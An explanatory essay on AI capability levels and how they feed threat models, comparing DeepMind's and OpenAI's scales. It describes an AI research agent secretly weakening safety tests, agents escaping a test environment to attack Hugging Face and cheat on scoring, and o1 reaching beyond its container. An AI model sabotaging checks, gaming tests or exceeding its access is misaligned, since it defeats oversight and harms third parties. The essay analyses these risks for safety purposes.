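# Capability levels for AI and what they can say about the requirements of threat models

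## What must a capability level say to be useful in a threat model?

A capability level is a named grade of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as "human-level AI" or "superintelligence". AI companies have written more technical levels into their safety policies. Discussions of how AI could cause a catastrophe use such levels because any serious account of one has to specify how capable the AI must be.

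A *threat model* is a step-by-step description of how a particular harm could come about. A *prerequisite* is something that must be true before one of those steps can happen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks. Its threat modelling for misuse covers what the AI system can do, who might use it, what they would do with it and how much damage would follow.

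Some threat models involve no malicious person and instead concern *misaligned AI*, meaning AI that knowingly acts against what its developers intend. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a broad sense. The reason for the harmful output must lie somewhere in the system or its training, but the system need not be able to state it. If an assistant jokes about death because nobody told it that the user is at a funeral, it has made a mistake but is not misaligned.

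### Ability, tendency and access

Whether a misaligned system carries out a step depends on its capabilities, propensities and opportunity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, roughly define a model as *capable* of something if it would usually succeed when it tried, barring unfavourable conditions. Its *propensities* are its behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may know how to teach someone to build a bioweapon and still refrain. *Opportunity* is the access a system has through its tools and permissions, and how closely anyone watches it.

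A capability level covers only what a system can do. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, separates capabilities from propensities and affordances. Its text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists fourteen capabilities, including long-horizon planning and evading human oversight. The ten propensities it lists include power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems. Access to tools and the level of human oversight fall under another heading, "affordances and other systemic risk sources".

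A recent incident shows how much a capability level leaves out. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, describes the episode as a combination of two risks: that a model misbehaves, and that it can accomplish something dangerous. OpenAI could have learned from an exact grade for hacking skill that its models were able to exploit a hole in the test environment, but not that the hole existed or that the models would exploit it.

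Some experimental evidence supports treating the factors separately. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and evasion of monitoring. It multiplied the three scores, so a very low score on any one pulls the product down. It then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only when a model both completed a harmful objective and escaped a monitor. The combined score and the average failure rate correlated at 0.84 across models, and at 0.57 across individual models and scenarios. The higher correlation is less impressive than it looks, because evading monitors counts towards both the score and the failure. "Evasion" also includes skills such as deception, so capability is not cleanly separated from the other factors. Still, GPT-5.2 and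 Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on capability, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to fail, a difference that a capability level alone would have missed.

The factors are also not independent. One reason given in Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* is that people will use more capable AIs more and give them greater access. A rise in capability therefore tends to increase opportunity, though how much depends on the people granting the access.

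### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Suppose a company has an AI research agent write tests to catch deception in the company's next model, and the agent secretly weakens them. The tests still run and produce plausible numbers. Reviewers approve them, and the company releases a model with a fault that sound tests would have found. Shah and colleagues regard this kind of sabotage as harder to defend against than direct harm, because it involves novel research that people may struggle to verify.

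A condition is *necessary* for a step if the step cannot happen without it, and *sufficient* if it guarantees the step. Some skill at safety research is necessary here, because an agent that could not write a working test would not keep the job, and could not tell which small changes would do damage unnoticed. But skill is not sufficient, because a skilled agent may have no tendency to cheat, or the company may catch a bad test by trying every new test on a model with a planted fault. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, similarly argues that loss of control in general requires both strong capabilities and the propensity to use them to take control.

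The difference between necessary and sufficient abilities matters most when a developer argues that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a harm, which Shah and colleagues call an "inability" case. The argument works only if the harm requires the missing ability. An agent better than every human at everything would have the skills that the sabotage requires, but an agent far below that level might manage it too. A company that treated that level as necessary would consider its systems safe for too long. The opposite mistake, treating a necessary ability as sufficient, causes alarm about systems that have neither the tendency nor the access to do harm.

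A prerequisite also applies to only one route to an outcome. Research skill is necessary for *this* way of ending up with bad safety tests, but an incompetent agent and an inattentive reviewer could produce them without it.

### What "this threat needs AGI" leaves open

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it. The claim "this threat needs AGI" gives little information about what the research agent needs to succeed.

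A general capability level such as AGI does not identify which tasks a system can do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), who introduced Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI in *Position*, note that a popular definition of AGI leaves two questions open, "what tasks?" and "which people?" Sabotage depends heavily on predicting what a reviewer will notice. An agent might be excellent at that but still fall short of AGI because it is poor at spatial puzzles.

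The choice of people to compare the agent with matters just as much. The agent might match an average adult, a trained safety researcher, or the best in the field, but it has to beat the particular reviewers checking its work, with whatever tools they have. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most company safety frameworks instead compare a new model with existing AI systems. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of acceptable increases can add up to a level of danger that nobody would have accepted at the start.

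A capability level must also specify reliability, because a success rate far too low for one threat can be enough for another. If an agent must weaken 20 tests without anyone noticing, and each alteration has an independent 90% chance of escaping notice, the chance that all 20 escape is about 12% (0.9^20). At 99% per alteration, it is about 82%. Other threats need only one success. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt, and 300 independent attempts with no penalty for failure, will succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

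Cost and speed are missing as well. If finding one undetectable flaw takes a month of heavy computing, someone may question the expense. Cheap, fast work is less likely to draw attention, and Shah and colleagues think that just automating present human abilities and running them at much larger scale and speed could produce results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish.

Finally, it is unclear what "AGI" refers to in the sentence. It could be a bare model, which takes in text and puts out text. It could be a model inside a *harness* (many researchers write "scaffold"), the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young stress how much the two can differ, because the harness feeds the model a stream of emails, files and messages and turns its output into real actions. It could also be a thousand copies of the model working at once, some writing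 the tests and others reviewing them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* finds a similar ambiguity in company thresholds, which often don't specify whether they concern a model's raw ability or its ability in a given setting, such as when an expert attacker is using it.

### Five tests for a clean reference point

A level is a clean reference point for a threat model if it passes five tests.

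1. It names the ability that the threat's causal step uses. For the research agent that would be something like "can alter a safety test so that it misses a fault and still passes expert review". "Does research as well as someone with a doctorate" is close by, but it is a different ability. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which convened experts to work towards standard risk tiers, wanted tiers to make clear how hazardous capabilities relate to expected harm. Naming the ability is only half the job, because the measurement has to capture it too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) starts from established threat models, draws out the capabilities they rely on, and then checks whether existing studies validly measure them. It rates the plausibility of loss of control as weak on present evidence, and attributes that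 to immature methods of evaluation, which is no sign that the risk is low.

2. People can observe it before the harm. Huang and colleagues point out that loss of control is fully observable only after the fact, when it may be too late to act, so a level that people can confirm only at that stage gives no warning. A *capability-defined milestone* depends on what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it, while an *impact-defined milestone* depends on the effect AI has on the world. Transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, is an impact-defined milestone.

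3. It states reliability and resources: how often the system succeeds, with which tools, in how much time, at what cost, and with how many attempts or copies. Without these, a failed test is hard to read. The system may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too little computing time or a poor harness. For this reason, developers who sign the Code of Practice undertake to match the harness and tools that they expect the model to have in use.

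4. It holds for uneven ability profiles. AI systems tend to have a *jagged profile*, in which some abilities are far stronger than others by human standards. In people, the skill to corrupt a safety test usually comes with broad professional competence, so a general grade would serve as a fair stand-in. An AI could have the specific skill without the rest, or the rest without the skill. A clean level gives the right answer in both cases.

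5. Two informed judges would agree on whether a system has reached it. This is a test of wording as much as of measurement. OpenAI's safety framework, in passages that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, sets thresholds at capabilities that would bring "a meaningful increase in risk of severe harm". Two people could have the same test results in front of them and part ways over "meaningful".

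These tests can conflict. The level suggested for the research agent describes the right ability, but checking it would take staged reviews with real experts, who might disagree about whether a given weakness was a flaw or a defensible choice. A benchmark score avoids that disagreement but measures something further from the ability in question. A level that fails a test can still be useful, but the threat model must then supply what the level leaves out.

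### Who uses capability levels

Forecasters use capability levels as milestones and estimate when AI will reach them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes forecasting AI's ability to undermine control in the assessment of loss-of-control risk, along with studying how often and why systems use that ability. Shah and colleagues suggest using forecasts of when a model will reach a threshold to schedule the preparation of protections.

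Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy that defines capability thresholds for triggering stronger security and deployment controls, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) records. OpenAI derives its thresholds from a threat model for each category of risk it tracks, and its internal Safety Advisory Group approves each threat model.

Governments have relied partly on the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for its capability. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and US Executive Order 14110 set reporting thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup>. Assessors can agree on such a number and check it before any harm occurs, but it doesn't specify any ability. Such thresholds also become outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the Code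 of Practice's safety chapter warned that the EU threshold, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, might cover hundreds within a few years.

Under the Code, signatories normally define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They also estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* notes that a company therefore has to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, when it might otherwise have used its discretion around the time of release.

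## What do Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI measure, and how well do they track risk?

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI grade an AI system as a whole, by how well it performs compared with people and across how wide a range of tasks. The tiers that companies write under the Code of Practice, by contrast, each concern a single risk. Morris and colleagues published the Levels of AGI in 2023 and revised them in September 2025. They wanted a shared vocabulary for comparing models, measuring progress and assessing risk. They followed the example of the levels of driving automation, which gave policymakers and engineers a common way to discuss self-driving cars.

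### Six principles

Morris and colleagues began with nine existing definitions of AGI and related ideas. These ranged from the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation, to OpenAI's charter, which speaks of systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. From the strengths and faults of the nine they drew six principles for a usable definition:

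1. It should concern what a system can do, whatever the process behind it. An AGI need not think like a person or be conscious.
2. It should require both generality and performance. A model that attempts almost anything but often gets its code or its sums wrong does not qualify.
3. It should cover cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are optional.
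4. It should depend on potential. A system that could do a job counts even if the law stops anyone from using it for that job.
5. Its test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even if those are harder to score.
6. It should mark stages along the way to AGI as well as the end point.

The first and fourth principles suit a threat model well because they define each level by what a system can do, which people could in principle confirm before the system causes any harm. The fifth is less helpful, because the tasks that people value are not always the ones that a threat depends on. Morris and colleagues lean towards adding dangerous skills, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, to a future benchmark and testing them in isolation. They also acknowledge that making such a benchmark public could help malicious people optimise for those skills.

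### The grid and its "most tasks" rule

The scheme is a grid with rows for performance and two columns for generality. "Narrow" means a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | n/a | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
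| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and Gemini, as of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None listed |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None listed |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None listed |
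| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None listed; this cell is artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

The 2025 revision keeps the ratings from 2023, so the empty cells are no guide to the systems of 2026.

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, this means adults who are literate and fluent in English.

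A general system is rated at the highest level it meets or exceeds on most tasks. A Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, though it may be Expert or Superhuman on some of them. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics. They therefore rated the models Emerging overall.

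The rating depends heavily on what "most" means. Suppose a system takes 100 tests and reaches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on 70 of them, the 60th on 20, and the 10th on the last 10, which is still as good as an unskilled person. The system is Exceptional if a level requires 70 passes, Competent if it requires 90, and Emerging if it requires 95.

Morris and colleagues don't specify the required share of tasks. They expect it to be very high but probably short of 100%, since individual people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. They also don't specify which tasks belong in the set or whether some should be compulsory, because such a benchmark needs contributions from many organisations and disciplines and would have to keep growing as testers thought of new tasks. That is a fair reason for not publishing one in a first paper, but until someone settles these questions,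 two informed judges could rate the same results three levels apart.

Settling them would make ratings consistent but would not tie a rating to a threat. For example, the research agent that weakens safety tests has to predict what reviewers will notice. If an agent must pass 90% of tasks to earn a rating, this prediction could be among the 70 strongest tasks of an agent rated only Competent, or among the 10% that an Exceptional AGI is allowed to fail.

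Morris and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They recommend that the documentation published with a leading model list its mixture of levels as well as its overall rating. They also warn that the order in which a system gains skills matters for safety, because it might become strong at chemical engineering before it becomes strong at ethical reasoning. For a threat model, the mixture is much more useful than the rating if the developer has tested the skill the threat needs.

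### Narrow, general and the space between

Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance. That is a matter of degree, yet the grid reduces it to two columns. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that forecasting an agent's likely impact requires knowing *how* general it is. They propose five grades above a null value:

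- G.1: one task, such as a single game. AlphaGo belongs here.
- G.2: a family of closely related tasks. Waymo's self-driving cars belong here.
- G.3: several domains that draw on different cognitive abilities. The examples are ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024.
- G.4: the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: all human cognitive tasks.

These grades cover systems that the grid's two columns leave out. A system that could write software, operate a computer and write persuasive emails, but do little else, would fit neither column, and it might have every capability needed for a serious cyberattack. On the five-grade scale, it would be a G.3. But the grades still show only how many domains a system covers, not which ones, so an agent that can only drive and an agent that can only break into computers could both be G.2.

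*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's follow-up to the Levels, drops the two columns and divides cognition into ten faculties. Three people worked on both papers. Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine them. Testers would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, then report where the system falls in the human distribution for each faculty. The resulting profile of strengths and weaknesses suits the uneven abilities of AI systems better than a single grade.

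The profile is closer to what a threat model needs, but still falls short. A high score for social cognition would be relevant to the saboteur's skill at predicting reviewers but would not establish it. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers have yet to show how each faculty relates to performance on practical tasks, and that faculty tests cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do. Good tests are also scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026) launched a public competition to build the missing evaluations when they announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

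The percentiles in the two schemes are not interchangeable either. Burnell and colleagues compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, while the comparison group in the Levels is people who already have the skill. Few adults can write code that exploits a software flaw, so a system could beat 99% of the general sample at it and still be worse than the median professional.

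### What percentiles leave out

Percentiles rank a system against individuals. If a million people have some skill, 10,000 of them are at or above the 99th percentile. The specialists who check an AI company's most sensitive work may well come from that group, so an Exceptional rating does not imply that a system could deceive them.

Many threat models also set an AI against an organisation, such as a bank's security department or an army. People in an organisation divide up work, keep records and check one another's mistakes, so a system could outperform every member of a security department and still lose to the department. Many copies of a mediocre system could also work together to beat one good analyst. The Levels have no grade for a system's performance against an organisation or for the combined performance of its copies.

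The levels also don't distinguish between systems that outperform every human. A system counts as an ASI whether it is slightly or enormously better than the best person at most tasks. Morris and colleagues expect an ASI to have some abilities that no human has, and they suggest decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals as examples. But a percentile can't measure how far such abilities exceed human ones, so anyone writing a threat model that relies on superintelligence has to specify what kind they mean.

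The levels account for reliability only indirectly. Morris and colleagues count unreliable answers against a system's performance, but they set no success rate and do not specify whether "90th percentile" applies to a system's average attempt or its best one. The choice can matter a great deal. Burnell and colleagues note that a generative AI system can produce very different results when it repeats the same task. They want testers to report that uncertainty and to measure speed as well as ability.

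The Levels of AGI leave out cost, which is a common fault. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, reports that costs vary with the amount of text an agent processes and the harness around it, and that existing evaluations fail to account for this.

A system's level can also depend on who is using it. Morris and colleagues estimate that DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, was Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people could not write prompts that got its best images. They conclude that benchmarks should approximate performance in deployment. A threat model involving misuse should use the performance a determined attacker could get out of the system, which may be considerably higher than what an ordinary customer gets.

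### Autonomy and the risk table

Morris and colleagues describe capabilities as providing prerequisites for risks, but do not claim that capability determines risk. They add a second scale for how much of the work people hand over to the AI. A capability level "unlocks" a level of autonomy when people could successfully deploy and adopt AI in the corresponding role. Their table gives the capability levels at which this is possible and those at which it is likely. The version below shows only the likely ones.

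| Autonomy level | Division of work | Likely unlocked by | Example risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Human does everything | n/a | Existing risks |
| 1: Tool | Human controls the task and automates minor parts | Competent Narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when a human asks | Expert Narrow AI, Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
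| 3: Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Expert Narrow AI, Competent AGI | Treating AI as a person, rapid social change |
| 4: Expert | AI leads, human guides or does sub-tasks | Expert AGI | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5: Agent | AI is fully autonomous | Exceptional AGI, ASI | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Misalignment appears only in the last row. In the accompanying text, Morris and colleagues expect the risks from all narrow systems, and from general systems below Expert AGI, to come more from human actions, whether accidental or malicious. At Expert AGI they expect economic disruption. They think many concerns about existential risk are most likely to arise at Exceptional AGI and ASI, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal.

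Separating autonomy from capability improves on a single scale, because people can choose to give a very capable system little autonomy. The placement of misalignment is harder to defend. The research agent that weakens safety tests works under human review, which makes it a collaborator or an expert in this scheme. The example risks in those rows include job losses and excessive attachment to AI, but not an AI working against its developer. The table doesn't claim to be complete, and Morris and colleagues call for a fuller analysis of the risks at each level, but someone who used it as a checklist would still start looking for misalignment too late.

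The description of full autonomy in "Levels of AGI" assumes a system that can act "in an aligned fashion" without continuous oversight and knows when to consult a human. A misaligned agent running unsupervised doesn't fit that description, even though misalignment is the first risk listed beside it. The simplest way to resolve this is to read the autonomy scale as a forecast of when each way of working will go well. Read this way, the scale doesn't predict whether people will hand over control sooner, which may be the more important question for a threat model.

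### How Google DeepMind's safety plan uses the levels

In their approach to severe harm, Shah and colleagues plan for systems at the Exceptional AGI level. They chose this level "for illustrative purposes" and say that no single level can mark where the risks begin, because different harms depend on different capabilities.

Google DeepMind relies much more on specific abilities than on the level when deciding which risks to address now. Its plan covers agents, reasoning systems and AI that does AI research in roughly the way human researchers do. It also covers systems with some concepts or skills that unaided people cannot easily understand, which is consistent with the level, since an Exceptional AGI may be superhuman at some tasks. The plan defers the possibility that a system will edit its own parameters. It also defers goal drift, in which a system learns so much while running that its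 concepts change, and its goals with them. In 2025, Google DeepMind thought models' ability to learn this way was far too weak for goal drift.

Shah and colleagues also defer new risks from superintelligence, because they do not yet know which capabilities would produce them. This is reasonable only if people can notice those capabilities before they do harm. Shah and colleagues argue that AI ability does not usually jump when computing power and research effort grow gradually. They accept that this growth could become very fast once AI automates research, leaving people little time to react, and they propose using AI to speed up safety research too. A system could gain a capability that produces new risks without changing level, so people would need to watch for those capabilities specifically.

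### The levels and the Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents in the July 2026 test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by the independent evaluator METR.

Nobody can say with confidence what level the systems were at without an agreed set of tasks and an agreed share that a system must pass. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), published a few months before the attack, describes leading systems as showing "competent performance in coding, mathematics, medicine, and general knowledge". That sounds like Level 2, but the paper uses "competent" in its everyday sense and doesn't give a percentile.

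If the agents were Emerging or Competent, the scheme would lead an analyst to look mainly for human causes. Some causes were human, since a mistake in the test gave many of the agents impossible tasks, and a shared software store let them find one another. But the attack also involved misalignment in Shah and colleagues' sense, because no person told the agents to attack another company, and METR found that agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

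If the agents were Exceptional, Morris and colleagues predicted the type of failure rather well. They describe deception in pursuit of a badly specified goal, which closely resembles the projects to fool the test's automated scorer. METR concluded that the attack grew out of those projects. But skill at hacking is poor evidence that a system beats 99% of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. A more natural description is that the agents were very strong at the skills this attack needed, whatever their general level. Morris and colleagues allow for such cases when they write that uneven ability may unlock more autonomy for particular tasks, but they make no matching allowance for misalignment in their account of risk.

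The agents' autonomy did not depend on their level either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let them work without a person approving each step. A developer can do that with a system of any level, including one that is not ready for it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel separate autonomy from "efficacy", an agent's power to affect its surroundings, and give lower efficacy grades to agents confined to simulated environments. That distinction is useful here, but a grade assigned before the test would have been based on the assumption that the confinement would hold.

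Rating one agent at a time would also have missed part of what made the attack possible. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating whole systems, including any built-in tools, rather than bare models. That would help with a team of agents designed by a developer, but this group formed during the test, so nobody could have evaluated it beforehand.

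Publishing each model's mixture of levels might not have given outsiders any warning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Documentation written for a model's release comes too late if the model does harm before then. The principle of judging potential before deployment applies to such a prototype only if the developer rates it before giving it tools and a task.

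## What do OpenAI's five levels tell a risk analyst?

OpenAI's five levels are roles that an AI system might fill, such as "chatbot" and "agent", whereas Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI are grades of performance.

OpenAI presented the scale to its staff at a meeting on July 9, 2024. A spokesperson described it to Bloomberg, whose July 11 story also ran as NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving*. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels and planned to collect comments from employees, investors and the board, then possibly adjust the levels. Later that month OpenAI posted on X that the levels were "a work in progress" and that it would share more soon, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024).

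Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* quotes the short definitions below from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. The fuller descriptions come from Bloomberg's story.

| Level | Short definition | Fuller description |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | The kind of AI available in 2024 |
| 2: Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Does basic problem-solving as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
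| 3: Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Can spend several days acting for a user |
| 4: Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Comes up with new innovations |
| 5: Organisations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | None |

An analyst who had only the short list could place a system a level or two higher than one who had read Bloomberg's story, because the short list's descriptions are easier to meet. A thermostat takes actions, but it can't spend several days working through a user's errands. A search engine can aid in invention without inventing anything.

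### What became of the levels

OpenAI's leaders told staff in July 2024 that the company was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. That September, CEO Sam Altman said that o1, a model that plans its approach before answering, had brought OpenAI to the beginning of Level 2. According to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024), he added that Level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly".

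OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised or fuller version since, and it has come to describe progress in other ways. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) uses the length of the tasks that AI can do and the size of the discoveries it can make. OpenAI expected very small discoveries in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones from 2028. It also called AI systems "spikey", meaning that their capabilities are uneven, which makes them hard to place on any single scale. OpenAI still uses roles to describe progress too, and in September 2026 it said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

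At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in the same month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as also calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The five levels can't be used to judge whether he was right about the era, because AGI is not one of them. When OpenAI announced the levels, Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether AGI would arrive at Level 5, Level 4 or an unlisted Level 6, and where superintelligence belonged.

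### Role ladders and performance ladders

A *performance ladder* ranks AI systems by how well they do a range of tasks compared with people, while a *role ladder* ranks them by the roles people can use them in. Like a job title, a role such as "agent" gives an analyst some idea of how a system fits into people's work, but not of how well it performs. One agent may get half its travel bookings wrong while another runs a week-long software project without a mistake.

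OpenAI's levels don't come with a set of tasks or success rates. Only Level 2 has a definite comparison group, people with doctorates working without tools, but OpenAI didn't say which subjects they studied or what makes a problem "basic". Only Level 3 has a duration. Axios suspected that AI companies were moving their "hand-waving from one set of words to another", because "human-level problem solving" might be as hard to specify as AGI.

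The levels also measure different things. Level 1 is about language, Level 2 about skill compared with people, Level 3 about acting over time, Level 4 about producing something new, and Level 5 about doing many kinds of work together. Unlike Morris and colleagues, OpenAI combined capability and autonomy in one scale, so a system might move from Level 2 to Level 3 because it became more skilled, or merely because someone gave it a better harness.

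Altman placed o1 at the beginning of Level 2. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the model had to exploit a flaw in software running in a container, a sealed-off compartment on a computer. Axios reports that when the container turned out not to be running, o1 scanned the network and found the information it needed on another machine. This was far short of several days of independent work, but an analyst who took "reasoner" to mean a system that only answers questions would not have expected it.

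In November 2026 OpenAI proposed almost the opposite kind of scale. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. To measure progress, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They did not say where to set the first limit, only that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

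Perplexity is a clear improvement on "innovator" because it is a single quantity, and two laboratories that test a model on the same text in the same way should get the same number. But an analyst can't tell from the score alone whether a model has an ability that a threat requires, so someone would still have to find out at what score people can no longer monitor a model.

### Manheim's objections

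David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, responded to the Bloomberg report with two objections. The first was that the upper levels are labelled human-level AI but describe superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as a mind that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many very general domains. Bostrom's examples include systems that think much better than people and systems that combine many smaller minds. Manheim thought an AI producing innovations beyond human reach could be the first kind, and an AI replacing a whole organisation would be the second. He thought even Level 2 might qualify, because such systems already work so much faster than people.

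If he is right, OpenAI's scale goes from a clever assistant to something that could outmatch humanity, with few levels in between. Whether he is right depends on which organisation and which inventions OpenAI had in mind. An AI that could do all the work of a major power's armed forces might well be superintelligent, but one that could run a small shop need not be. The criticism of the name is weaker, since OpenAI's short definitions describe only the second level as "human-level".

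Manheim accepted that OpenAI might mean systems no more capable than people and their organisations. In that case, he argued, the five descriptions are separate applications, pathways or outcomes rather than levels. This led to his second objection, that OpenAI had given no reason to expect them in that order. Plenty of people act for others without being able to solve problems at doctoral level, and grocery stores, taxi companies and factories often run without any employee who has a doctorate. GPT-5, he wrote, might be an organisation that could not innovate, or an innovator that could not work alone for several days. He suspected that the levels were mainly marketing, meant to make progress look predictable.

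The examples of shops and taxi companies show that the order of the levels isn't logically necessary, but AI could still follow it. Employees of these businesses have common sense and practical experience that an AI may lack, and an AI might need unusually strong reasoning to make up for that.

### Does the order hold?

Some systems have already reached a higher level without reaching the lower ones. The protein program AlphaFold helps scientists invent drugs but can't hold a conversation, so on the short definitions it is an innovator but not a chatbot. Waymo's self-driving cars take actions but aren't designed to solve physics problems.

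OpenAI was presumably thinking of general-purpose systems built on language models, and the evidence for those is harder to interpret. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. The same month, Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science. These systems are innovators on either description of Level 4. Yet agents still fail at many ordinary jobs. In results Anthropic published in November, its Claude Fable 5.2 matched a human professional on 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index test.

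OpenAI never said what share of such projects a system must succeed on to count as an agent. AI became an innovator before it became an agent only if that share is more than 41.3%. Two analysts could therefore agree on every result and still disagree about whether agents arrived first, as planned, or have yet to arrive.

Altman's remark about Level 2 enabling Level 3 is more useful than the levels themselves because it is a causal claim. A model that can plan a solution to a problem is better placed to carry out a long series of actions, so there is reason to expect better reasoning to produce better agents. This doesn't imply that agents will become dependable before AI starts making discoveries.

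### The case for the ladder

People can grasp the difference between a chatbot and an agent without understanding percentiles. This may make OpenAI's levels more helpful to a minister or a company director than a precise scale they will never use.

The step from answering to acting also matters in its own right, because a system that can only give advice needs a person to carry it out, and that person may notice that something is wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran commands themselves. If someone had needed to type in each command, the attack would have required people who were willing to help or who didn't notice what they were doing. So an analyst who learns that a company is replacing its chatbots with agents has good reason to recheck every threat model in which human hesitation was a safeguard.

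Level 5 also compares AI with an organisation, which the Levels of AGI do not, but it is hard to tell when a system has reached it. In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski, two OpenAI employees writing in their own name, consider how AI might enter a company's hierarchy "beneath, beside, and between us". If AI arrives in that way, a company could hand over its work one task at a time while people remain in many of the posts. Informed observers could then disagree for years about whether AI was doing the organisation's work or helping people to do it.

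### Which level would a hidden aim require?

A developer might want to know which level an AI would need to reach before it could pursue a hidden aim over several weeks. The research agent that weakens safety tests, for example, would have to pursue the same aim across many separate tasks, keep track of what it had altered, and look innocent to its reviewers throughout.

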